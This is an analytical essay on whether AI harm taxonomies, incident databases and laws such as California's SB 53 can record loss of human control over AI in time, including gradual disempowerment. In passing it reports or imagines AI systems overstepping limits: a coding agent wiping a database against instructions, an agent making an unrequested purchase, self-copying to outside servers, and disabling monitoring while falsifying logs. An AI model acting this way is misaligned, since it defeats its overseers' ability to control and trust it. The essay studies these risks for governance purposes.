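# Does loss of human control over AI have an injured party before it is irreversible?

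## What are harm schemes, and what is loss of control?

An affected-party harm scheme is a taxonomy, incident database or legal definition that classifies AI problems by who suffered and how. One example is the AI harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Many of the records that researchers, companies and regulators keep of AI problems also start with who was hurt. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or stop AI systems. According to one argument in AI governance, harm schemes cannot record loss of control until it is too late to reverse.

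Harm schemes handle cases like wrongful arrest well. Suppose police run a picture from a shop camera through a face-recognition program, the program returns the wrong man, and officers arrest him. The incident form is easy to fill in because the victim is known, the injury is a night in a cell, and the custody record gives the date.

Suppose a town's welfare office starts using an AI system to suggest decisions on claims. In the first year, caseworkers check every suggestion. Later they check only the ones that look odd, then they sign whatever comes up, and after some years nobody in the office could decide a difficult claim without the system. The office may well handle claims as competently as before. The change is important, but someone filling in an incident form would struggle to name a victim or an injury, and could only guess at the date.

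### Harm, hazard and capability

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to an interest. A person has an interest in something if what happens to it leaves them better or worse off. The arrested man had an interest in his liberty, and the night in the cell set it back.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss, even if no one has suffered one yet. The term comes from safety engineering, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. In the arrest case, the hazard is that police officers treat a computer match as sufficient grounds for an arrest. This hazard exists even in weeks when every match is correct.

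Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use "capability" to mean what an AI system can do under ideal conditions. Here, the capability is the program's ability to pick one face out of millions of photographs, which hurts nobody by itself.

Researchers disagree about whether loss of control is a hazard or a harm. Barrett and colleagues report that the more common view treats it as a hazard. On this view, someone whose well-being depends on a system that nobody controls any more is in danger but has not yet been harmed. They also report a dissenting view, which they credit to Gomez (2025), that losing control over an AI is already a psychological harm, whatever happens afterwards. If Gomez is right, people are injured as soon as control is lost.

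### Two official definitions

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary tool that helps AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts developed it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its rules for the most advanced models are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

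The second definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts. In its loss of control scenarios, one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead said "no clear path to regaining control", wording that Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) still quoted in June 2026 in *Signals in the Noise*. Under the 2026 wording, loss of control includes a system that people could recapture, but only with great difficulty and at great expense, a case that Stix and colleagues had complained the old wording left open.

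The European definition is much easier to meet, at least on a literal reading. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. The incident fits the Code's wording because humans had failed to direct the model reliably, but it falls outside the Report's definition because people regained control with little trouble. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to cover such cases. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale, and the loss of one database would hardly qualify.

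### Forms and degrees

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active from passive loss of control. In the active form, the AI system's behaviour undermines control, for example when it disables the software that monitors it or copies itself to another server. In the passive form, people come to rely on AI so heavily, for decisions or for important functions of society, that they lose control even though no system resists them. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners from security, intelligence work and AI safety, describe how operators in an organisation review AI agents' output less critically as the agents prove useful, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually transfer authority that they never intended to give. The welfare office is an example of passive loss of control.

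The Report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active form. Its chapter on human autonomy has some modest evidence on the passive form. In one clinical study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI assistance had dropped by 6% three months after a hospital tool for AI-assisted diagnosis was introduced. That is a real loss of skill, but it is far less serious than a society being unable to run itself, and research on how AI use affects people's thinking is still at an early stage.

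Loss of control also varies in speed, separately from whether it is active or passive. Barrett and colleagues contrast a decisive loss of control, an overt and quick takeover, with an accumulative one, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until a trigger tips the system into loss of control. An active loss of control can be gradual, for example if an AI agent spends months quietly collecting passwords, and a passive one can be fairly sudden, for example if a ministry signs away an entire function in one afternoon. Older writing on AI safety mostly described a powerful system as either under human control or not. Newer work, as Bollinger and colleagues recount, adds slow erosion of control through drift and dependency, including what some researchers call gradual disempowerment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* calls gradual emergence the most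 likely course.

Loss of control also comes in degrees, and the most developed scale is in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues. The paper reviews 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and finds 40 scenarios that would count as loss of control under at least one of four current definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for a cost estimate, and the paper places these on two axes, severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the chain of harm).

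Three degrees came out of this:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. That figure is an inflation-adjusted version of the line that the US Department of Homeland Security drew in 2011 for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event. The wiped database belongs here, and so does a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, after a user had told it only to find the cheapest option.
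- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage or suffering that people can contain in the end, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people manage to pull the machines offline. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The remaining four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

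Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, because even the least costly of the concrete scenarios cost about $30 billion, above the $1.4 billion threshold.

Persistence is hard to price, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes of the scale. In practice, the scale therefore ranks scenarios by economic damage. A handover of decisions that causes no measurable damage has no position on it, however complete or permanent. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their scope because it is too uncertain for their method.

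### Control of a model and direction of society

"Loss of control" can mean that operators cannot steer a model or switch it off. It can also mean that people no longer direct outcomes in society, so that what happens to claims, budgets, prices or laws no longer depends much on what any human decides. People arguing about loss of control often switch between the two meanings.

Either can happen without the other. If an AI agent copies itself to a rented server and runs there for a week before anyone finds it, its operator has lost control of a model, but the courts, shops and town council carry on as before. In the welfare office, any manager could switch the system off, so nobody has lost control of a model in the European sense. But the managers won't do it, because claims would pile up with nobody able to decide them.

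Some accounts fall between the two senses. Barrett and colleagues point out that a larger system may end up in a hazardous state even if each AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it. Bollinger and colleagues likewise treat loss of control as a property of the system in which a model operates, including its institutions and overseers. But the official definitions and most of the extinction scenarios concern models, while the worry about missing victims arises mainly from the social sense, so it helps to check which sense each step of an argument uses.

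### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Affected-party harm schemes need a victim, an injury and a moment.
2. Loss of control is a change in who directs outcomes.
3. The harms of that change are diffuse, collective or counterfactual.
4. These harms appear only after correction has become impossible.
5. Therefore, harm schemes cannot register loss of control in time.

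The first premise is a claim about documents, so anyone can check it by reading them. For example, under the European Commission's chapter, a company reporting a serious incident must give its start and end dates (approximate if the exact dates are unclear), the resulting harm, and "the victim or affected group".

The second premise uses "loss of control" in its social sense. A pensioner may receive the same payment on the same day whether a caseworker or an AI system set the amount, so a change in who decides need not affect anyone's bank balance or health.

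The third premise combines three ideas, which the welfare office can illustrate. A diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people, as when every claimant in town waits one extra day and nobody thinks the delay worth a complaint. A collective harm falls on a group as a group. The townspeople used to govern welfare policy through their elected council, and no single resident held that power or could report its loss as a personal one. A counterfactual harm can be identified only by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. A claimant may be poorer than if an experienced caseworker had looked at her file, but no caseworker did, so there is no second decision to compare with the first.

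The fourth premise is that the harm becomes visible after the last correction date, the latest time at which people could still restore their control, whether or not they know it. For the welfare office, this might be the day the last caseworker who can judge a hard claim retires. Stix and colleagues come close to this premise when they call loss of control a "creeping problem". They write that it may be difficult to say when control was lost, and that society might already be on course for a severe case whose harm has yet to turn into damages. Bollinger and colleagues raise a related worry about regulation. Some rules assume harms that regulators can foresee, and others improve through experience with deployed systems, but learning from experience works poorly if the first serious harm is irreversible.

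In the conclusion, "in time" means before the last correction date. The first three premises alone support only the weaker conclusion that harm schemes record loss of control badly or late. A late record can still be useful if people can act on it, and only the fourth premise rules that out.

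## What must a case contain before a harm scheme can record it?

According to the first premise, harm schemes need a victim, an injury and a moment. The CSET framework is a good test of this because *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) spells out what a case must contain. The framework grew out of a year in which CSET annotators classified about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories and other reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did.

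In this framework, a case is an AI harm only if it has four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and something the system did.

None of the four required elements is a date. Hoffmann and Frase list the time and place of an incident as optional details, along with the weather and the number of people injured. CSET's annotators do record the date, but they may estimate the year and month, and they leave the fields blank if the sources don't support an estimate. So this scheme can record a case without a precise moment, though checking for a victim and an injury takes longer.

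### Who can be a victim

Hoffmann and Frase require an entity because harm is unlikely to occur unless something experiences it. The entity can be a person, a group of people, a company, a product, a piece of infrastructure, a government agency or the natural environment. In the welfare office, the claimants and the office itself would each count as an entity.

CSET's annotators also apply a working version of the framework, a taxonomy, to the AI Incident Database. The taxonomy is stricter than the framework, and how strict it is depends on the type of harm. Tangible harm is material, like a broken arm, lost income or a damaged car, so a third party can check afterwards whether it happened. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who sees a violent video online. An onlooker may notice the child crying, but the child could be harmed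 without crying.

Annotators assessing tangible harm must decide whether a specific, potentially identifiable entity suffered it. Under the guidance in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, nobody has to know who the victims are, as long as the information exists and someone could in principle find it. Patients who got a wrong cancer diagnosis from a faulty AI tool qualify, since a hospital would have their records. The answer is "no" if annotators can only describe the victims as a class.

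For intangible harm, such a class is enough. One of CSET's examples is everyone whose pictures developers used to train image generators. The guidance also accepts groups that share only a place or an activity, such as visitors to a park or Twitter users. "Residents of the town" would presumably qualify too, and the taxonomy covers harm to civil rights and democratic norms, which could apply to them. If the elected council sets welfare policy on paper but the AI system decides it in practice, an annotator could record an intangible harm to the residents, even if nobody is poorer or sicker as a result.

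Annotators might not do so in practice. CSET's annotators were most consistent about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one of their cases, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the action. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would see emotional distress and therefore harm. A council's gradual loss of influence over welfare policy is much harder to classify than the camera case.

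The direct link is a bigger obstacle. The harm must be one that would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour, though the AI need not be the sole cause. Being part of a system that caused harm is not enough, so Hoffmann and Frase exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, which happened because staff had not set the brakes after a maintenance check. They include the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model had difficulty classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians.

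The welfare office looks more like the metro. The AI system makes reasonable suggestions, and the office loses control because caseworkers stop checking them. But Hoffmann and Frase accept that an AI system can cause harm even when it works as expected and people use it as intended. The caseworkers would also still have their skills if the office had never bought the system. An annotator could therefore defend either answer on whether the system caused the harm.

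Even the requirement that a case involve an AI system can exclude a relevant one. CSET's taxonomy leaves out rule-based programs and traditional automation, so it omits an equation for kidney function that underestimated the risk to Black patients. Hospitals had used the equation for decades, and it probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. A welfare office that handed its decisions to a rule-based program could become as dependent on it as on an AI system, but the taxonomy would not count the result as an AI harm.

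### Harm that has not happened

The CSET framework can record a case without an injury. A case is a harm event if harm definitely occurred, but it can also be recorded as a harm issue if there was only a reasonable probability that harm could have occurred.

Hoffmann and Frase illustrate this with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way just in time, it is a near miss, because only luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone in future. Uber had a real near miss in 2016, when one of its cars drove itself through a red light and almost hit another vehicle.

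The empty junction also weakens the requirement of a victim. The four elements require an entity that "experienced" the harm issue, but nobody was there. The only possible victims are pedestrians who might be crossing next time. The same is true of another of Hoffmann and Frase's examples, the tendency of self-driving cars to lose track of lanes and obstacles in snow. Developers can find this problem in testing before any car has hit anything.

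This helps with active loss of control. If the AI agent that spends a week on a rented server does no damage there, an annotator could still log the case as a harm issue, provided there was a reasonable probability of harm. But that probability is hard to judge. People know that running red lights eventually causes crashes because drivers have been doing it for a long time. They have far less experience with escaped AI agents, so the annotator would have to rely on someone's forecast.

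Near misses help less with passive loss of control, where the harm is mostly intangible. CSET's annotators do not separate events from issues for intangible harm, because the line is too unclear and the reports seldom have enough detail. A town that has lost its say over welfare policy would look the same in this part of the record as a town that may lose it in ten years, even though the second town still has time to act.

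The taxonomy does have a field for who was making the decisions. Annotators record whether the AI system operated without human oversight, operated while a human could override it in real time, or only provided information to a human who actively chose to go ahead. Someone tracking loss of control would want this information, but the field describes a system at the time of one incident, and it depends on how closely outsiders can see what the humans were doing. The caseworker who signs whatever the system produces is still, on paper, a human who chooses to go ahead, and a newspaper report about one wrong payment is unlikely to reveal that she stopped reading the files years ago.

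The AI Incident Database includes incidents that don't meet CSET's definition of AI harm. Its *CSETv1 Charts* count 13 annotated incidents in public administration, of which 9 meet the definition, and 16 in law enforcement, of which 14 do. But a case must first reach the database, which depends mainly on journalists.

### Cases that never become incidents

By October 2025 the database held more than 1,200 incidents. Hoffmann (2025) used them in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* to work out how AI systems come to hurt people. In the first of two stages, Hoffmann examined more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated, looking for recurring patterns in the events that led from the use of an AI system to the harm.

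This produced six mechanisms. Three involve an intention to harm: developers build a harmful system, users misuse a system its developers did not mean to be harmful, or attackers compromise a system. The other three are unintentional: the AI fails, the humans who should oversee it fail, or a system that works as intended does damage because of the setting in which people use it. Hoffmann calls the last of these integration harm.

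The incidents in the first stage were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since 2023. In the second stage, Hoffmann therefore sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms still fitted. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents.

The failures of human oversight are the most relevant to loss of control, and some had victims who are easy to identify. For example, the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition software to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a British visa. Two staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have alerted anyone that something was wrong. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas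 and began deportations.

Human reviewers had nominal control in this case but exercised very little of it. The case is on record because the software's output was bad and people lost their visas. If the software had been accurate, the reviewers could have been just as passive and no innocent test-taker would have had a complaint. An incident database can record failed oversight when it leads to wrong decisions. The welfare office makes decent decisions, so such a database would not record its failed oversight.

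Integration harms show that the database can sometimes record harm that no individual could have noticed. The Chicago police rolled out ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound, in 2016. An evaluation published in 2024 found that in the six years after the rollout, the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase. It also found that officers were slower to reach people who had called 911 and less likely to arrest the perpetrator. A caller could not have known that a patrol car would have come sooner without ShotSpotter, because finding that out required comparing the years before and after the rollout. Hoffmann counts this as AI harm even though it has no single victim and no single date, but the evidence took years to become available.

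Hoffmann also concludes that, so far, the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities. Many of the incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems, such as an algorithm in Arkansas that wrongly calculated the hours of home care for more than 19% of the disabled people in one programme. This is a fair warning to policymakers who regulate only the most powerful models, but it is weaker evidence about loss of control, because Hoffmann argues from examples without calculating a correlation, and the data end in 2025. The database would also miss damage that journalists do not write up as incidents. If the most capable systems did most of their damage in such ways, the correlation would look weak even if it were strong.

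Hoffmann acknowledges that many harms "do not materialize in discrete instances" and leaves them out of the study because an incident database cannot easily capture them. Hoffmann's examples are AI's energy consumption, the damage that overreliance on AI does to education, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Overreliance in education closely resembles passive loss of control.

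This is the best support in CSET's work for the first premise, but it supports only part of that premise. Students who learn less are easy to find, and "they learned less" adequately describes an injury, but there is no occasion on which the injury happened.

### Lost autonomy as a category of harm

A scheme might do better if it had a category for loss of control. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) provides one. A working group of more than 25 volunteers developed the taxonomy from over 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of reports about AI and algorithms. The taxonomy divides nine types of harm into 69 specific harms.

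One of the nine types is autonomy. Its first entry is "autonomy/agency loss", in which an individual, group or organisation loses the ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals. This fits the welfare office after its last experienced caseworker has left. Elsewhere, the taxonomy has entries for the concentration of power and the loss of critical thinking. Another entry covers loss of trust in institutions and weakened checks and balances, and lists over-dependence on technology among the causes.

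The scheme by Abercrombie and colleagues can record a harm before it happens. Annotators mark each harm as actual if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, and as potential if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. They could therefore record a potential loss of agency in the welfare office while there was still time to retrain the staff.

Two features of the taxonomy make a loss of agency hard to record. Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as damage to third parties, and the office that chose to use the system is arguably not one. The claimants and the townspeople are third parties, but the annotator would have to argue that they lost the ability to decide, which is less obvious than the office's own loss of skill. The annotator also needs an incident to annotate. The working group tested its categories by making over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents from the repository,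 and it deliberately concentrated on near-term risks and documented harms. The category for lost agency therefore covers only cases that somebody has already reported for another reason or recognised as a loss of agency.

Abercrombie and colleagues compare nine taxonomies, of which only four cover autonomy: their own, one from the privacy group EPIC, Sony's taxonomy for speech generators, and the sociotechnical taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues, which draws on a survey of 172 papers. CSET's framework and the 2023 work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) towards a definition of AI incidents do not cover it. Even Critch and Russell's taxonomy, which is devoted to risks on the scale of a whole society, has no category for autonomy in the comparison.

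A determined annotator could still find a category for loss of control in most of these schemes. Eight of the nine taxonomies cover political and economic harm, which is where Abercrombie and colleagues put the concentration of power, and CSET lets users add their own categories. But nothing in the schemes would prompt someone to record loss of control if they were not already looking for it.

### California's SB 53

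Researchers can be flexible about what counts as harm because a database entry doesn't expose anyone to a fine. A law that requires companies to report incidents has to be more definite. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

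The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
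- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

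The law names loss of control but doesn't define it, and treats it as a critical safety incident in its own right only after someone has died or been physically injured. The agent that spent a harmless week on a rented server would not qualify under that heading. Neither would the coding agent that wiped a company's production database, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

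California's requirement of an injury was a political concession, and the state could have written a wider definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing less than three weeks before the bill became law, lists the changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns, including narrowing certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The same analysis quotes a warning from the first *International AI Safety Report* that waiting for stronger evidence of a risk could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible.

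The clause on deception still does not require harm, which makes it the clearest exception to the first premise in any of these schemes. If a model disables its monitoring and falsifies the logs to hide it, the developer may have to report it even though nobody has lost anything. The harmless week on the rented server would also qualify if the agent had deceived its developer to get there and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

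The exception is narrow because it covers only deception that bears on catastrophic risk, which the law measures in deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident. A model that uses access its developer left open has deceived nobody. The clause can apply before anyone is harmed, provided there is a credible prospect of a great many victims in one later incident. A slow handover of decisions involves no deception and leads to no such incident. The welfare office would fall outside the law even if its system ran on a frontier model.

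The reporting form focuses less on victims than the definition does. A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. Unlike the European Commission's chapter, the form has no required field for who suffered.

SB 53 also requires disclosures that do not depend on an incident. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Their published safety frameworks must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight. These documents use the law's definition of catastrophe and are closer to hazard analysis than to a record of harm, but they can reach the state before anything has gone wrong.

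### Where the premise fits

The table compares the requirements. CSET's taxonomy and SB 53 each have two rows because their requirements differ by type of case.

| Scheme | Victim required? | Injury required? | Dated event required? | Near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET framework | Yes, but a group, an agency or the environment will do | No, a reasonable probability of harm is enough | No, the date is optional | Yes, as harm issues |
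| CSET taxonomy, tangible harm | Yes, specific and potentially identifiable | No | An incident, but the date can be blank | Yes |
| CSET taxonomy, intangible harm | Yes, but a class is enough | No, a risk of harm is enough | An incident, but the date can be blank | Yes, but not separated from actual harm |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Yes, a third party, including groups and society | No, potential harm is enough | A reported incident | Yes, as potential harm |
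| SB 53, weights, catastrophe and loss of control | Yes, in effect | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53, deception of the developer | No | No | Yes | Yes, if catastrophic risk is materially higher |

The premise fits most of SB 53's definition almost exactly. Where the law names loss of control, it requires a dead or injured person and a date. The premise does not fit the deception clause, and it fits the two research taxonomies only if a "victim" can be any group that someone can describe and an "injury" can be one that is reasonably likely. Read that broadly, the premise rules out few cases, because a critic could call the victims of almost any loss of control "the public" and argue that harm to them is likely.

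The harder requirement to meet is that something must have happened, because annotators classify incidents drawn from reports, and people report events. A more accurate first premise would be that harm schemes need a reportable event and some idea of whom it has hurt or might hurt. An AI agent that escapes to another server can meet that standard, at least in CSET's framework, without injuring anyone. The welfare office has trouble meeting it, because nothing may ever happen there that a journalist would write about or a company would have to report.

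## What changes when AI systems direct outcomes instead of people?

According to the second premise, loss of control is a change in who directs outcomes, so the welfare office has lost control even if it pays every claim correctly and on time. But one office is a small matter, and anyone who uses the premise to support a worry about whole societies must also explain why people would give up decisions in many places at once, and why that would matter if the results stayed good.

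In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that AI could remove that need. They repeated the argument in *Position* (2025), a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" broadly, to mean how well any system, whether an AI model or a national economy, satisfies what people want. They think today's economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned, partly because people steer them explicitly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people in ways that nobody designed as a safeguard. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it can't treat all of them badly for long. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment. They suspect it accounts for most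 of the alignment we see, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

People influence what the economy produces by spending money, which most of them earn as wages. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply one, and she can pay for it because an employer finds it worthwhile to hire her. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and the share of output paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work instead, wages disappear, and most people lose their say in what the economy produces unless they have some other income.

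States depend on people for taxes, staff and force. The closest thing to a test case for a state that depends on them less is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources. Such a state needs less from its citizens, who take less part in politics, and it can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would be in a similar position. It might need its citizens even less if AI could replace police and soldiers, because an oil state still needs people in those jobs, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and still is one.

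The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce and pass on most ideas, a creed could spread even if it were disastrous for people.

This shift can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Students stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer people able to do it and makes the AI more necessary. Fixing one problem can also create another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone a basic income, people no longer need wages, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as a process with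 many agents and no single defining event.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while a shrinking share of decisions involves them. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than before, yet are marginal within the states that surround them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could come first. A simplified chart in the paper shows wages rising in the early years of automation and collapsing before it is complete.

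Relative disempowerment is the important case for the second premise, because it separates who decides from how people fare.

### Would everyone lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a critic accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. The critic points out that someone owns the data centres, so if human labour becomes worthless and AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among endless copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments can tax the wages. As long as people have the money, they decide which films, books and ideas find buyers, even if AI produces all of them.

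The critic finds it just as hard to see how the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most important governments. If their AI systems are honest and obedient, those systems will warn them that they are about to lose power, and the critic doubts they would still compete so fiercely that they lost it. The critic guesses that an outcome where well-aligned AI disempowers everyone is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

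Ownership does not guarantee that people keep control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's (2025) comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners can also end up like the managers of the welfare office. If markets move too fast for any human to follow and AI systems choose every investment, shareholders still receive the income but direct very little.

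In an online discussion, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors addressed competition, arguing that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might be unable to solve collective action problems. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate peace or invent cleverer ways of threatening each other. The author was not certain, and thought the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

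The two sides also use the word "misaligned" differently. The critic thinks the scenario is convincing only if the AI is misaligned or power ends up with a few humans. Kulveit and colleagues think societies can drift even while each AI system does exactly what its operator asked. A system that maximises a tobacco company's sales is aligned with the company but not with its customers. If that counts as misalignment, much of the disagreement disappears.

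Other critics say that gradual scenarios leave out opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious conflict. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the path could branch or reverse. A commenter in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum discussion of the paper, asked why no politician could win an election by promising to stop the starvation.

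Jedlička is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, such as governments protecting wages or regulating culture, and they propose countermeasures. They expect companies that profit from automation to weaken this resistance over time by spending some of the profit on changing laws and opinions. But they never estimate how strong that effect is compared with pressure from voters who have just lost their jobs, and Jedlička's factor of ten is also a guess.

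The critic also tried to build the strongest version of the scenario and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and their AI systems don't try to seize power but do pursue pointless aims when they can get away with it. People who tolerate this get ahead, adopt beliefs that justify their tolerance, and prefer AI systems that play down the danger. People who object deploy less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks.

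So the scenario is coherent, but nobody has shown that it is likely. The narrower claim that most people would lose influence if institutions stopped needing them has better support, and even the critic largely accepts it.

### Counting who can decide

Kulveit and colleagues describe the change in words. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, try to make it measurable. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their model is built on decisive coalitions, which are sets of participants who can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to settle the decision.

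Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. For example, suppose five people run a town's water company by majority vote. Any three of them can decide, and there are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the board has ten minimal decisive coalitions. Now suppose AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

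| AI members | Trios with no AI | Trios with no human | Average number of humans in a trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

Replacing humans with AIs changes who belongs to the minimal coalitions, but there are still ten of them, each with three members, so tracking only their number and size would miss the change. The average number of humans per coalition falls steadily, but the number of trios that can decide without any AI drops from ten to four with the first replacement. After the third, every trio includes at least one AI, and one consists entirely of AIs.

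The two remaining humans still have some power at that point, because if they agree, they need to win over only one AI member. But if all three AI members are copies of the same model and always vote alike, they always form a majority, and the humans' votes make no difference. A count of possible coalitions would include majorities that never form, so it would have to be combined with evidence about how members actually vote.

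Moon and Boudreaux use the term "AI enfranchisement" for giving seats to AI systems, and they describe two other pathways. In one, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If two of the five human members retire and the company automates their work, any two of the remaining three can make a decision. The minimal coalition shrinks from three to two, so the size metric does reflect this change.

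The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the people who decide. The board might keep all five human members but ask an AI system to cut forty possible repair plans to three. Every trio would still be entirely human, but none could adopt any of the 37 plans the board never saw. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls this pathway the most subtle and practically invisible. An analyst could detect it by counting the coalitions that can adopt each of the forty plans, but would need the full list.

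The welfare office poses a similar difficulty, because the caseworker officially decides each case but in practice the AI system does. The metrics give opposite results depending on which one an analyst records as the decision-maker, and only recording the AI system helps detect loss of control.

### The end state

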